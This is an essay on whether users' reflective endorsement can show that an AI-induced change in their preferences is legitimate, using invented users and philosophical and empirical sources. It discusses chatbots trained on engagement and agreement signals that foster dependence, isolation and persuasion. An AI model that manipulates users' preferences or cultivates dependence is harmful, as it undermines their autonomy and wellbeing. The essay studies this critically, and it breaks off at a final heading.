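# Reflective endorsement as a test of whether AI-induced preference change is legitimate

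## How AI systems change what their users want

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after some thought, of one of their own wants or values. A runner who is pleased that he has come to like early mornings endorses that preference, while a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes does not endorse her craving. The idea comes from moral philosophy and is now applied to AI systems, which hundreds of millions of people talk to every week, some about private troubles and some for months. These conversations can change what people want as well as what they know, which raises the question of which changes are acceptable. One proposed answer is the reflective endorsement test, under which a change is acceptable, or even a benefit, if the user approves of it on reflection or would if they reflected.

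Ana and Ben are two invented users. Ana began talking to an AI assistant because she had to pass a compulsory statistics module. A year later, long after the exam, she reads about sampling bias for fun and is thinking of changing career. Ben started at about the same time, with questions about recipes and a quarrel at work. A year later, he would rather spend an evening with the assistant than with his friends, and he usually does. Both say they are glad about how the year went.

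It is natural to be pleased for Ana and to worry about Ben, but it is harder to say what justifies reacting differently. If being glad of a change in one's preferences is enough to make it legitimate, the two changes are equally legitimate.

### Preferences, beliefs and means

A preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes. Ben ranks an evening with the assistant above an evening with his friends. A value is a lasting preference that the person treats as a standard for what to want. Ana would have one if she came to think that nobody should hold an opinion without looking at the data. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define preference much more broadly, as any mental process that produces liking or disliking, including automatic ones. They include habits and emotional reactions because AI systems can act on those too.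 The definition based on ranking is more useful for Ana and Ben, since Ben's case is a reversal in how he ranks two options.

Both definitions depend on the distinction between beliefs, which represent how the world is, and wants, which aim at how it should be. Strictly, preference change is a change in what a person wants for its own sake, and it is easily confused with two other things.

A changed belief or a newly learned means can look like a changed preference. Suppose the assistant had helped Ben notice that his friends were mocking him behind his back. He would avoid them, but he would still want the same things from friendship. Ana learned a new means. In her first month she found that playing with simulated data got her through the exercises faster than rereading her notes, so she did more of it, but her goal was still to pass the module. There was good reason to think she had come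 to want statistics for itself only when she carried on after the exam. A rough check is to remove the belief or the goal and see whether the new desire remains. If Ben learned that the mockery never happened and rang his friends that evening, his preference had not changed.

From outside, the difference is hard to see. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of choice that machine learning researchers most often use, called Boltzmann rationality:

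$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person picks option $c$, and $U$ is how much they value what follows. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option (at zero they choose at random). In Ben's case, $U$ represents his preferences and the weights in the average represent his beliefs. If he picks the assistant more often than he used to, his preferences or his beliefs could have changed, or he could be tired and choosing carelessly, which would lower $\beta$. We can't tell which from a log of his choices alone. Franklin and colleagues cite a similar formal result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), that nobody can recover both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behaviour without assumptions about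 what is reasonable to want. Asking Ben directly helps somewhat, although people misreport their preferences and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. Ana may always have cared about getting things right, in which case statistics gave her a new way to apply a value she already held. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call that a change in what she wants or a discovery about what she wants.

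A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as the wish to be rid of a prejudice. It can also concern how preferences form. Ana might welcome a teacher who talks her into new interests but object to an app that uses slot-machine tricks to give her the same interests. Franklin and colleagues call wishes of this second kind "preference-change preferences" and hold that a person can approve of a new preference and still have a complaint about how it formed.

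### Why chatbots raise the question

Books, teachers and friends all change what people want. A chatbot differs in that its developer can train it on what users do afterwards, such as whether they come back the next week or report doing better in six months. These signals record a result but not how the system produced it.

Ana comes back because there is more to learn, and Ben because he now wants the assistant itself. A third user might come back because he is dependent on it. He feels uneasy on days without the assistant, finds his use hard to regulate, lets it get in the way of the rest of his life, and may well wish he could stop. A count of return visits cannot distinguish these three cases, and training that raises the count will strengthen whichever behaviour happened to raise it. Ben's change could therefore happen without anyone at the company intending it.

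Developers already train on such signals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reported that rewarding replies likely to keep the conversation going, and unlikely to make the user ask for a different one, raised retention by about 30% at day 30. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues studied a mental-health chatbot in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They found that in simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return that a reward built from 26 signals did. This figure is rough, because they trust their simulation to rank rewards but not to measure the size of their effects. Still, an agreeable chatbot and a useful one can evidently have similar retention numbers.

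Franklin and colleagues also sketch three ways an environment can change a person's preferences. It can act on them directly. It can act through ability, because people on average prefer what they find easy, or through behaviour, because doing something repeatedly can create a taste for it as well as express one. Ana's year looks like the ability route, since patient explanation got her past the stage where statistics was merely difficult. Ben's looks like the behaviour route, made easier by a companion that is available at two in the morning. But Ana also formed a habit and Ben also got better at putting his feelings into words, and knowing the route does not tell us whether the change was acceptable.

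### What could tell Ana from Ben

Ana's and Ben's changes are both large, both users opened the app freely, and the company profits from both, so none of these facts distinguishes the two cases. Perhaps loving statistics is a better thing to want than a machine's company, but judging the cases that way replaces Ben's ranking with the observer's. It also ignores facts that might matter a good deal, such as whether Ben's friends were unkind or whether Ana dropped hers too.

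A preference change is legitimate if it was brought about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new preference is a good one. If a tutor got Ana to love statistics by lying to her about her talent, the change would be illegitimate even though the result is good.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, a contested term for improper influence. They accept processes that people start for themselves, such as learning and deliberately shaping their own character, but not induced addiction or the manipulation of preferences. Their reason, drawn from the philosopher Colburn's work on autonomy, is that subliminal or unconscious influence leaves people with preferences whose origins they cannot correctly explain, because they never noticed the process that produced them.

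This fits the extreme cases well but is less decisive for the two users here. Ben can explain his year by saying that the assistant listens, doesn't judge and never gets bored. If the developer had trained the assistant to please him because pleased users return, his explanation would leave out an important cause. Yet the same training could have produced the encouragement that kept Ana going through the chapter on regression, and she knows nothing about it either. If hidden causes make Ben's change illegitimate, they seem to make hers illegitimate too, unless some hidden causes are harmless, in which case we need a further principle to identify them. Self-initiation doesn't settle the matter either, because Ana set out to pass an exam, not to acquire a passion.

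### Two ways to go wrong

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that it would be a mistake for an assistant to leave its users' wants alone. She starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them seem fine and others don't, and AI systems can increasingly affect which changes happen. She concludes that a system can fail by preventing legitimate value change as well as by causing illegitimate value change.

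Libertarian paternalism, an approach to public policy that steers people's choices without restricting them, shows how the second failure could come about. As Franklin and colleagues summarise it, its proponents accept influence that guides people towards the goals they already have, but not influence that changes those goals. This rule is appealing for AI assistants because it would give the assistant a reason to send Ben back to his friends. But the assistant would also answer Ana's questions only until the exam and then do nothing to encourage her further, since a love of statistics was never among her goals. People outgrow prejudices and discover vocations partly through conversation, and an assistant that held every user to their existing wants would hinder this.

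Telling the system to serve the user's preferences doesn't help either, because the instruction doesn't specify which preferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one limit of preference-based alignment is that its meaning becomes unclear once a person's preferences change. On a Friday evening, the system would have to choose between nudging Ben out of the door, which fits his preferences of a year ago, and staying to talk, which fits his preferences today.

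### What researchers have measured

AI systems are well known to influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and chosen the issues, moved agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI system raised them by about 21 pence.

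These are changes in attitudes and in a single small action, and they probably have more to do with what people believe than with what they want. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message length and typing speed, the number fell to about 12 and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. Someone who backs a policy after hearing so many claims about its effects may still want what they wanted before. They haven't necessarily learned anything either, because whether the claims were true made little difference to how well they persuaded people. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, and among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect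 any effect on donations. A year of daily conversation might have quite different effects, and the researchers name repeated exposure as an open question.

The measurement closest to Ben's case comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. With OpenAI's cooperation, they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and asked them at the start and the end whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could pick both). Among people randomly assigned personal daily prompts, the choice of AI rose by 11.6 points and the choice of a human fell by 10.3. Neither figure moved much among people assigned non-personal prompts, so the content of the conversations mattered, and familiarity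 with a chatbot alone doesn't explain the shift.

This may not be preference change in the strict sense. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people who had just spent five minutes telling an AI system about an emotional experience were more likely to choose an AI next time than people who had told a human stranger (70.1% against 45.5%). They also rated AI as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. The shift looks at least partly like a corrected belief about where to find a sympathetic listener, while the desire for one stayed the same. Ben could be an advanced case of the same thing. The month-long study cannot rule this out, and it relies on whom people say they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

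People can also want something more while enjoying it less. In a four-week experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI systems tuned to seek a relationship with the user increased attachment even as their appeal declined. Distress at separation grew each week, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking systems. This pattern could be benign, since attachment also deepens in good human relationships as novelty wears off. Still, if Ben's attachment had grown while his enjoyment declined, that would be a reason to suspect that his professed preference reflected dependence.

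There is little evidence covering a full year. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults twelve months after recording their motives for using AI. Stronger motives of every kind, including purely practical ones, predicted more problematic use later, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives. For the practical motives, using AI to manage feelings accounted for almost all of the link. Ben, with his recipes and his quarrel at work, would fit that pattern. But the sample is small, the link is a correlation, and the scale measures loss of control, so a user who has happily rearranged his life around an assistant could score low.

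## What the endorsement test asks and who proposes it

Scales of problematic use can miss a user like Ben, so the obvious next step is to ask him whether he is glad of how his preferences have changed. The reflective endorsement test builds on that question. Philosophers developed the underlying idea in the 1970s in their work on free will and autonomy. Two advocates of behavioural public policy later proposed a similar standard for judging when governments may steer people's choices. AI developers now use some of the same vocabulary to describe how their systems should behave, although these three groups don't all mean the same thing by it.

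### One question, many versions

To apply the test to Ben, a researcher has to decide which version of him to ask. His earlier self preferred an evening with friends, and a forecast of the coming year would probably have dismayed him. His later self is content. An idealised judge, here a hypothetical Ben who knows how the developer trained the assistant and how his friends feel about his absence, might side with either of them. All three choices are problematic because the earlier self hasn't lived the life he is judging, the later self already has the preference under review, and nobody can interview the idealised judge.

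The answer also depends on when Ben is interviewed. He might be delighted with the change in the first month, regret it in the sixth and be resigned to it after five years. A researcher who relies on the later self's judgment has to say how much later, or else look for approval that lasts.

It also matters what Ben approves of. He might enjoy his quiet evenings but find it a little sad that he prefers a machine, and so endorse the life but not the preference. Or he might endorse both but resent the process that produced them. Franklin and colleagues' "preference-change preferences" are about this process.

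Approval can also be actual or hypothetical. Actual approval is easier to observe, but people give it thoughtlessly or out of politeness. Hypothetical approval, meaning what Ben would say if he thought harder or knew more, avoids that problem, but somebody has to work out the answer on his behalf. The earlier self's approval usually has to be hypothetical, because nobody asked Ben at the start whether he would like to end up with the preferences he has now.

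Finally, the researcher has to decide how much approval proves. If it is sufficient, Ben's approval makes the change legitimate. If it is necessary, his disapproval would make the change illegitimate, but his approval wouldn't be enough to make it legitimate. If it is only evidence, she weighs it alongside other facts, such as how he sleeps and whether he still sees anyone. Much of the disagreement about the test is over this choice. Examples of brainwashing make it easy to attack the claim that approval is sufficient. It is hard to deny that approval is evidence, since even a sceptic would grant that a person's opinion of their own life counts for something, but a developer who accepts this still doesn't know what to do.

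Three judges, three objects and three roles give 27 combinations, and timing and the choice between actual and hypothetical approval add more. Most proposals use one of four versions. Under prior approval, the earlier self accepts the change in advance, or would have. Under after-the-fact endorsement, the later self approves of the result. Under idealised endorsement, the idealised judge decides. Under process endorsement, the person accepts how the change came about, or would accept it on learning the details.

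### A good change and a legitimate one

When someone approves of a change in their preferences, people often conclude both that the change was good for that person and that whoever caused it acted acceptably, without separating the two conclusions.

Suppose a surgeon removes a tumour from a patient who had refused the operation, and the patient is later grateful. Her gratitude is good evidence that the operation helped her, but it doesn't turn her refusal into consent. Conversely, Ben could read an accurate account of what happens to friendships when people neglect them, think about it for a month, choose the assistant anyway and end up lonely. The result would be bad for him, but he would have no obvious complaint against the developer.

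Still, there is some reason to let later approval repair a faulty process. In the law of agency, a client can ratify a purchase that her agent made without authority, and the purchase then binds her much as if she had authorised it from the start. But ratification generally requires the client to know the important facts, and the purchase hasn't changed the standards she judges purchases by. Ben's approval could fall short on both counts, because he doesn't know how the developer trained the assistant and what he is approving is a change in his own standards.

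After-the-fact endorsement is mainly relevant to whether a change was good. Process endorsement is a better test of legitimacy, because the person is endorsing how the AI changed their preferences.

### Frankfurt's willing addict

The philosophical source of the test is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire, which is one kind of meta-preference, is a desire about a first-order desire, such as the wish to be free of a craving for the drug. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving in order to understand her patients, without wanting it to make her take the drug. She has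 a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compared two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain. He sides with his desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is just as addicted but pleased about it, and if the craving faded he would try to renew it. In Frankfurt's view neither has free will, because each would take the drug whichever desire he wanted to act on. But the willing addict still takes the drug freely, since he acts on a desire that he has made his own. The dependent user who wishes he could stop talking to his assistant resembles the unwilling addict, while Ben, on the least charitable reading of his year, resembles the willing one.

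Frankfurt wanted to know when a desire is truly a person's own and when they are responsible for acting on it, not whether the dealer had behaved well. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), he went further and held that what caused a person to identify with a desire makes no difference to their freedom or responsibility. Anyone who used this theory to test whether influence is legitimate would have to accept Ben's approval however the assistant had obtained it. The theory therefore supports, at most, the claim that the preference now belongs to Ben.

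### The regress objection and Dworkin's condition

Even that weaker claim is open to an objection that Gary Watson raised in *Free Agency* (1975). Ben approves of his wish to spend the evening with the assistant. But his approval is one more attitude, so why should it represent what he really wants if the wish alone doesn't? If he also approves of his approval, the same question arises about that further approval, and so on without end. Anyone who says the series stops at the second level has to explain why it stops there.

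Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought that a person could end it by identifying decisively with a desire, which Watson considered arbitrary. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice and got the same total can reasonably stop, because she has no reason to expect a different result from a third check. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he relied instead on satisfaction, meaning the absence of any restless wish to alter one's desires. Since this absence is not a further attitude, it does not need approval of its own.

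These replies explain how reflection can end without being arbitrary, but they help less when someone else has been influencing the person who reflects. Checking a sum twice is worthwhile only if the person can add, and a year of agreeable conversation may have affected the judgment Ben uses to check his desires. Satisfaction is an even weaker safeguard, because training an assistant to keep users contented could produce it directly.

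Watson's own proposal was to drop the hierarchy of desires and look at what people value, meaning what they judge worth pursuing. The question for Ben then becomes why he thinks an evening with the assistant is better spent, rather than whether he likes wanting it. This is an improvement because judgments rest on reasons, which other people can examine. But the assistant can also supply reasons, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that these needn't be true to persuade.

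Gerald Dworkin dealt with outside influence more directly. In *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), he required that a person identify with their desires and do so with "procedural independence", meaning that the wrong kind of influence did not produce the identification. To apply this condition, we have to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Ben's approval then needs an acceptable origin rather than a third-order approval. (The regress didn't much trouble Dworkin anyway, because people don't in fact form approvals at many levels.) But the test is no longer self-contained, because someone has to judge which influences subvert and which improve, and they can't rely on Ben's approval when its origin is what they are examining.

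Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification, partly because it implied that a person could become more autonomous merely by learning to approve of desires he was stuck with. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Under this definition, Ben's autonomy would depend on whether he can still seriously consider giving up the assistant, whatever he decides. This is closer to an autonomy-based test than to an endorsement test.

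### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known proponents of libertarian paternalism, proposed a related standard in their book *Nudge* (2008). They wrote that nudges, such as reminders, labels and default options, should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2016) applies the standard to cases where only the chooser's own welfare is at stake, so it would not cover the complaint of Ben's friends, who miss him.

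In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) concedes that the phrase "as judged by themselves" leaves open whether to use people's judgments from before or after the nudge, and whether to use their actual judgments or the ones they would make with full information and no bias. He treats welfare as the ultimate goal and people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge promotes it.

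Sunstein divides the cases into three categories, and the standard works best where people have clear prior preferences. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but sometimes forgets, so he welcomes his doctor's text reminders. Sunstein compares such help to a GPS device, which picks the route but lets the driver choose the destination. An assistant that helps Ana pass her statistics exam provides the same kind of help.

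People with self-control problems are another category. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic warnings on the packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that he manages to quit, and he welcomes the warnings both before and after they work. The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of nudging, accepts that the standard applies here but doubts that many people would admit to such a problem. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control issue. He first told them that many people believe they do, which may have raised the figure. Lever (2021), in *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control*, argues that Sugden's method of identifying these problems is identical to Frankfurt's theory of desires about desires.

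The remaining category contains preferences that the nudge itself produces. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary's default health plan is cheap and has limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her default were an expensive plan with better coverage, she would like that one just as much. She would approve of either default, so her approval can't help whoever sets it choose between them. Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who used to enjoy talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings put him off, and now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it.

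Ana's new love of statistics and Ben's new taste in company both belong in this category, but they don't belong in the same part of it. Ana is closer to Mary, since a year ago she had no particular view about statistics as a pastime. Ben did have a preference, for his friends, and it was reversed, as Jonathan's was. A test that consulted the earlier self would pick up this difference. It would not show that Ben's change was a bad one, because Jonathan's earlier self would have objected too, and Jonathan is now a safer driver. (It is doubtful whether Jonathan changed what he wants for its own sake. Presumably he never wanted to crash, and the warnings made the danger clearer to him.)

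Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't pick out a single answer in these cases. *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (2024), which he wrote with the philosopher L. A. Paul, makes the same point about life-changing experiences. Sunstein thinks the standard still rules some things out. Gretchen starts choosing salads after her employer rearranges the cafeteria so that she sees them first. If she disliked them, the nudge would fail the test. To choose between two outcomes that people would be equally happy with, he suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they must choose actively. He is also uneasy about counting approval that the planner has manufactured, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero finds that he loves Big Brother. In these cases, then, Sunstein treats approval as close to a necessary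 condition and relies on other evidence of welfare to decide among the outcomes people would approve of.

Sugden's main objection, as Sunstein reports it, is that outside the self-control cases the standard depends on "latent preferences", the supposedly stable wishes of an inner rational agent whom our biases thwart. Sugden finds no good psychological basis for this agent and concludes that the standard is simply paternalistic. Sunstein is unmoved by the charge of paternalism because he and Thaler accept the label and intend the standard to limit what a paternalist may do. The psychological objection is harder to answer. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* also identifies a conflict between judging people's choices by their "purified" preferences and the finding in behavioural economics that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. If people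 have no settled preferences beneath their biases, removing the biases would not reveal any.

### What AI developers have written

Anthropic comes close to stating the test outright in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 description of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". The document gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want a lesson in how to write it.

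This version of the test is hypothetical, and it concerns reliance on the assistant, which can exist without any change in what a person wants. Read alone, the sentence makes endorsement both necessary and sufficient, but the surrounding text weakens that reading. Anthropic also tells Claude not to foster reliance that isn't in the person's "genuine interest", and to notice when it can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic advises it to provide that support while showing that having other sources of support matters.

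The sentence doesn't specify which self does the reflecting. This hardly matters for the person who asked for code, who probably wants the same thing before and after, but it matters a great deal for Ben. In practice, Claude would be talking to the present Ben and would have to predict what he would say if he thought it over. Claude would therefore be estimating whether Ben would endorse Claude's own influence on him. Full-information theories, which define a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant, face a similar difficulty about who works out the answer.

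Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic applies a version of process endorsement. It calls it a "red flag" for manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it expects would upset them if they found out. The test relies on how the same person would react with one more piece of information, and that reaction counts as evidence, since Anthropic calls the rule a heuristic. This test is more modest than the one for reliance and probably easier to apply, because predicting whether Ben would be upset by a particular tactic is simpler than predicting his considered view of his whole year. Anthropic also wants AI systems to help people "reflect in ways they would endorse". That is a sensible aim, but it brings back the regress, because people have to reflect before they can decide which ways of reflecting to endorse.

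OpenAI puts more weight on autonomy and benefit. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, includes a general principle of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, including their ability to use the tool according to their needs. For Ben, this favours what he actually wants now. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Some time on the site is presumably beneficial, so someone still has to decide whether the evenings Ben spends there benefit him.

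A more specific rule applies to Ben. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition also introduced a section titled "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. OpenAI placed the section at root level, the highest level of authority, so users and developers cannot override it. Ben's approval is therefore not sufficient under this rule, even if he explains that he has thought it over and wants the assistant to replace his friends. Under Anthropic's sentence about reliance, his considered approval could in principle be enough, although the surrounding advice about his genuine interest might still count against it.

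Both companies present these documents as statements of what they intend, and both acknowledge that their models sometimes behave differently.

The table below applies the main versions of the test to the two users. It assumes that Ana and Ben are sincere when they say they are glad, and that neither knows how the developer trained the assistant.

| Version | Judge and object | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
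| Prior approval | Earlier self, on the new preference | Probably no objection, though she never asked for it | Probably fails, since he ranked his friends higher |
| After-the-fact endorsement | Later self, on the result | Passes | Passes |
| Idealised endorsement | Hypothetical informed self, on the result | Probably passes | Uncertain, and depends on how one idealises him |
| Frankfurt's identification | Present self, on the desire that moves them | Passes | Passes, as the willing addict would |
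| Dworkin's procedural independence | Present self, provided the influence did not subvert their judgment | Depends on how the assistant encouraged her | Depends on how the assistant kept him company |
| "As judged by themselves", for preferences the nudge produced | The chooser, with welfare deciding between acceptable outcomes | Approval rules nothing out, so her welfare decides | Approval rules nothing out, so his welfare decides |
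| Anthropic on reliance | The person on reflection, on their reliance | Probably passes | Uncertain, and the wording does not say which Ben reflects |
| Anthropic on manipulation | The person on learning of the influence, on the process | Probably no red flag | A red flag if he would be upset to learn how the assistant influenced him |
| OpenAI on real-world ties | No endorsement needed; the rule covers the assistant's conduct | Probably no conflict | Conflicts if the assistant encouraged his withdrawal, even if he approves |

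## Whether being glad afterwards shows that a change was good

After-the-fact endorsement is the easiest version of the test to apply, since a developer only has to ask users whether they are glad of the change. Ana and Ben both pass it. Whether their answers show that the changes were good depends on a common inference, from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it".

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She calls this the Paper Argument, and it looks like good reasoning. By being "glad" of a choice, she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than having a warm feeling about it. Ben is glad in this sense if he prefers the year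 he had with the assistant to the one he would have had without it.

### Three arguments of the same form

But the same reasoning seems to support some bad decisions. In the Deafness Argument, the parents of a deaf baby called Stevie can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and learn to speak. If they decide against it, Stevie will probably grow into a happy man whose friendships and character have been shaped greatly by his deafness, and his parents will love that man and won't wish he were somebody else. They will be glad they refused the implant, so it seems they should refuse it.

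In the Teenage Mother Argument, a girl of fourteen is thinking of having a baby. She knows it would damage her education, but also that she would love the child and never wish he didn't exist. In the Army Argument, someone considers joining the reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being lazy and rather enjoys defying authority. The army would make him tough and respectful, and it would also make him value those traits. This case is the closest to Ana's and Ben's, because the experience changes the standards the person will later judge it by. Harman concedes that the Army Argument may seem sound, but she rejects it along with the other two.

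All three would be easy to dismiss if something were wrong with the later gladness. Harman gives the example of a drug that warps people's perceptions, so that they make terrible choices, harm themselves badly and are delighted throughout. Their gladness is unreasonable. She also imagines an expedition on which misleading evidence will convince the explorer that he has made an important discovery. Nobody who knew these facts in advance would take the drug or join the expedition on the grounds that they would be glad afterwards. Harman therefore considers only later approval that is reasonable and doesn't rest on misleading evidence.

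Stevie's parents meet both conditions. They know what an implant would have done for him, and it is reasonable to love one's son as he is. The recruit probably meets them too, since he may understand army life very well by the time he approves of it. Excluding deluded and misinformed users from a developer's survey would therefore rule out cases like the drug, but not cases like the army.

### Reflection for Desires

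To find out what could justify the inference, Harman formulates a principle that she calls Reflection for Desires. It applies when a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference for some outcome *p* in the future, and reasonably expects to be in no worse a position by then to know the facts or judge what is worth wanting. Under the principle, she should prefer *p* already. So if she can predict that she will be glad of a choice, she should prefer that choice now, and should therefore make it. (Strictly, the principle only helps someone who has already settled on the choice, because until then she can't predict that she will be glad of it.)

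The model for this is a principle about beliefs that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Suppose a patient knew that tomorrow's scan would make her 90% confident that her wrist is broken. It would be odd for her to be only 50% confident today, since her later self is better informed about the same question. The principle works because beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about her wrist is the same for both selves. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed target.

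At thirty, the teenage mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, and still reasonably prefer that her son exists. Her reason is that she loves him. She didn't have that reason at fourteen, because he didn't exist yet. The principle would require her to have the same preference at fourteen anyway, so Harman concludes that the principle is false.

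Harman insists that the mother's preference is reasonable in itself and not merely useful for her to have. One might object that love has clouded her judgment, and that if she accepts that the alternative was better, perhaps she ought to wish it had happened. But this would make an ordinary parent's attachment a kind of mistake. The deafness case is more controversial, because Harman thinks that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which many deaf people deny. She points out that she can refute the principle without this claim, as long as the parents of a deaf baby have no obligation to prefer that he stay deaf.

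Derek Parfit's example of two operations involves no attachment. A patient wakes up on Sunday unable to remember whether he had a very painful operation on Saturday or is about to have a less painful one later that day. He naturally hopes he had Saturday's, because then it would be over. Yet if he could have chosen on Thursday, he would have picked Sunday's. Some philosophers call his hope on Sunday irrational. Harman thinks each preference is reasonable when the patient has it, and that people have doubted this partly because they assumed a preference that is reasonable later must have been reasonable earlier.

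According to Harman, the philosopher Philip Pettit worried that her counterexamples show only that the principle fails where love is involved. She replies that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a restricted version. This seems too quick, because later approval is, as she accepts, a good guide in many ordinary cases, and it would be useful to know which ones.

### What explains the gladness

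The Paper Argument works because the evening's work will make things better, which explains both why Harman will be glad she did it and why she should do it. Her gladness is therefore evidence that she chose well. The teenage mother is glad because she loves her child, and she would be glad whether or not having him at fourteen was wise.

For this reason Harman treats predicted gladness as a reason to think a choice is right, but one that other facts can defeat. Two such facts appeared in the drug and expedition examples. She says the reason can also be defeated when the gladness arises from love for and attachment to someone, or when it arises because the person can't identify with who they would otherwise have become.

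Bayes' rule for updating probabilities expresses the same idea:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{glad})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{glad})}=\frac{P(\text{glad}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{glad}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how strong the evidence from gladness is. To take some invented numbers, if people are glad after 90% of their good decisions about how to spend an evening and after 30% of their bad ones, then learning that someone is glad triples the odds that she decided well. But if army life makes 95% of recruits glad they joined, including 95% of those who shouldn't have, the fraction is one, and their gladness is no evidence that they decided well, despite the high rate of approval. We need to know how often people approve of bad changes, and a survey of satisfied users can't measure that unless the researcher has some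 other way of identifying the bad ones.

Ben is probably glad partly because he is attached to the assistant. (It is unclear whether an assistant counts as "someone", but the attachment would explain his approval either way.) Ana may have trouble identifying with the woman she would have been if she had passed the exam and sold the textbook. Each therefore meets one of Harman's defeating conditions. This makes their approval weaker evidence than it looked, but it doesn't show that either change was bad.

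### Glad either way

"I'll be glad I did it" reasoning implies both that the teenager should have a baby now and that she shouldn't, so something is wrong with it. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will love Tommy and be glad she waited, since otherwise he would never have existed.

Harman thinks the girl can choose wrongly even if she will be glad either way, because being glad of either outcome doesn't make the outcomes equally good. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that having a baby now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

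Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave the family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine that he didn't exist, and if she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with her prudence. She would therefore be gladder about the worse choice. Satisfaction scores could mislead a developer in the same way, because Ben's attachment might lead him to rate the assistant higher than would a user it had encouraged to see his friends.

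The "as judged by themselves" standard has the same problem, and measuring welfare directly may not solve it. Paul and Sunstein acknowledge serious questions about whether the goods in two very different lives are comparable, and Ben's case raises those questions too. A researcher could measure his sleep and loneliness under both arrangements, but she would still have to decide how much a quarrelsome friendship is worth compared with a peaceful evening, and the two possible Bens would disagree about that.

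### Becoming a vampire

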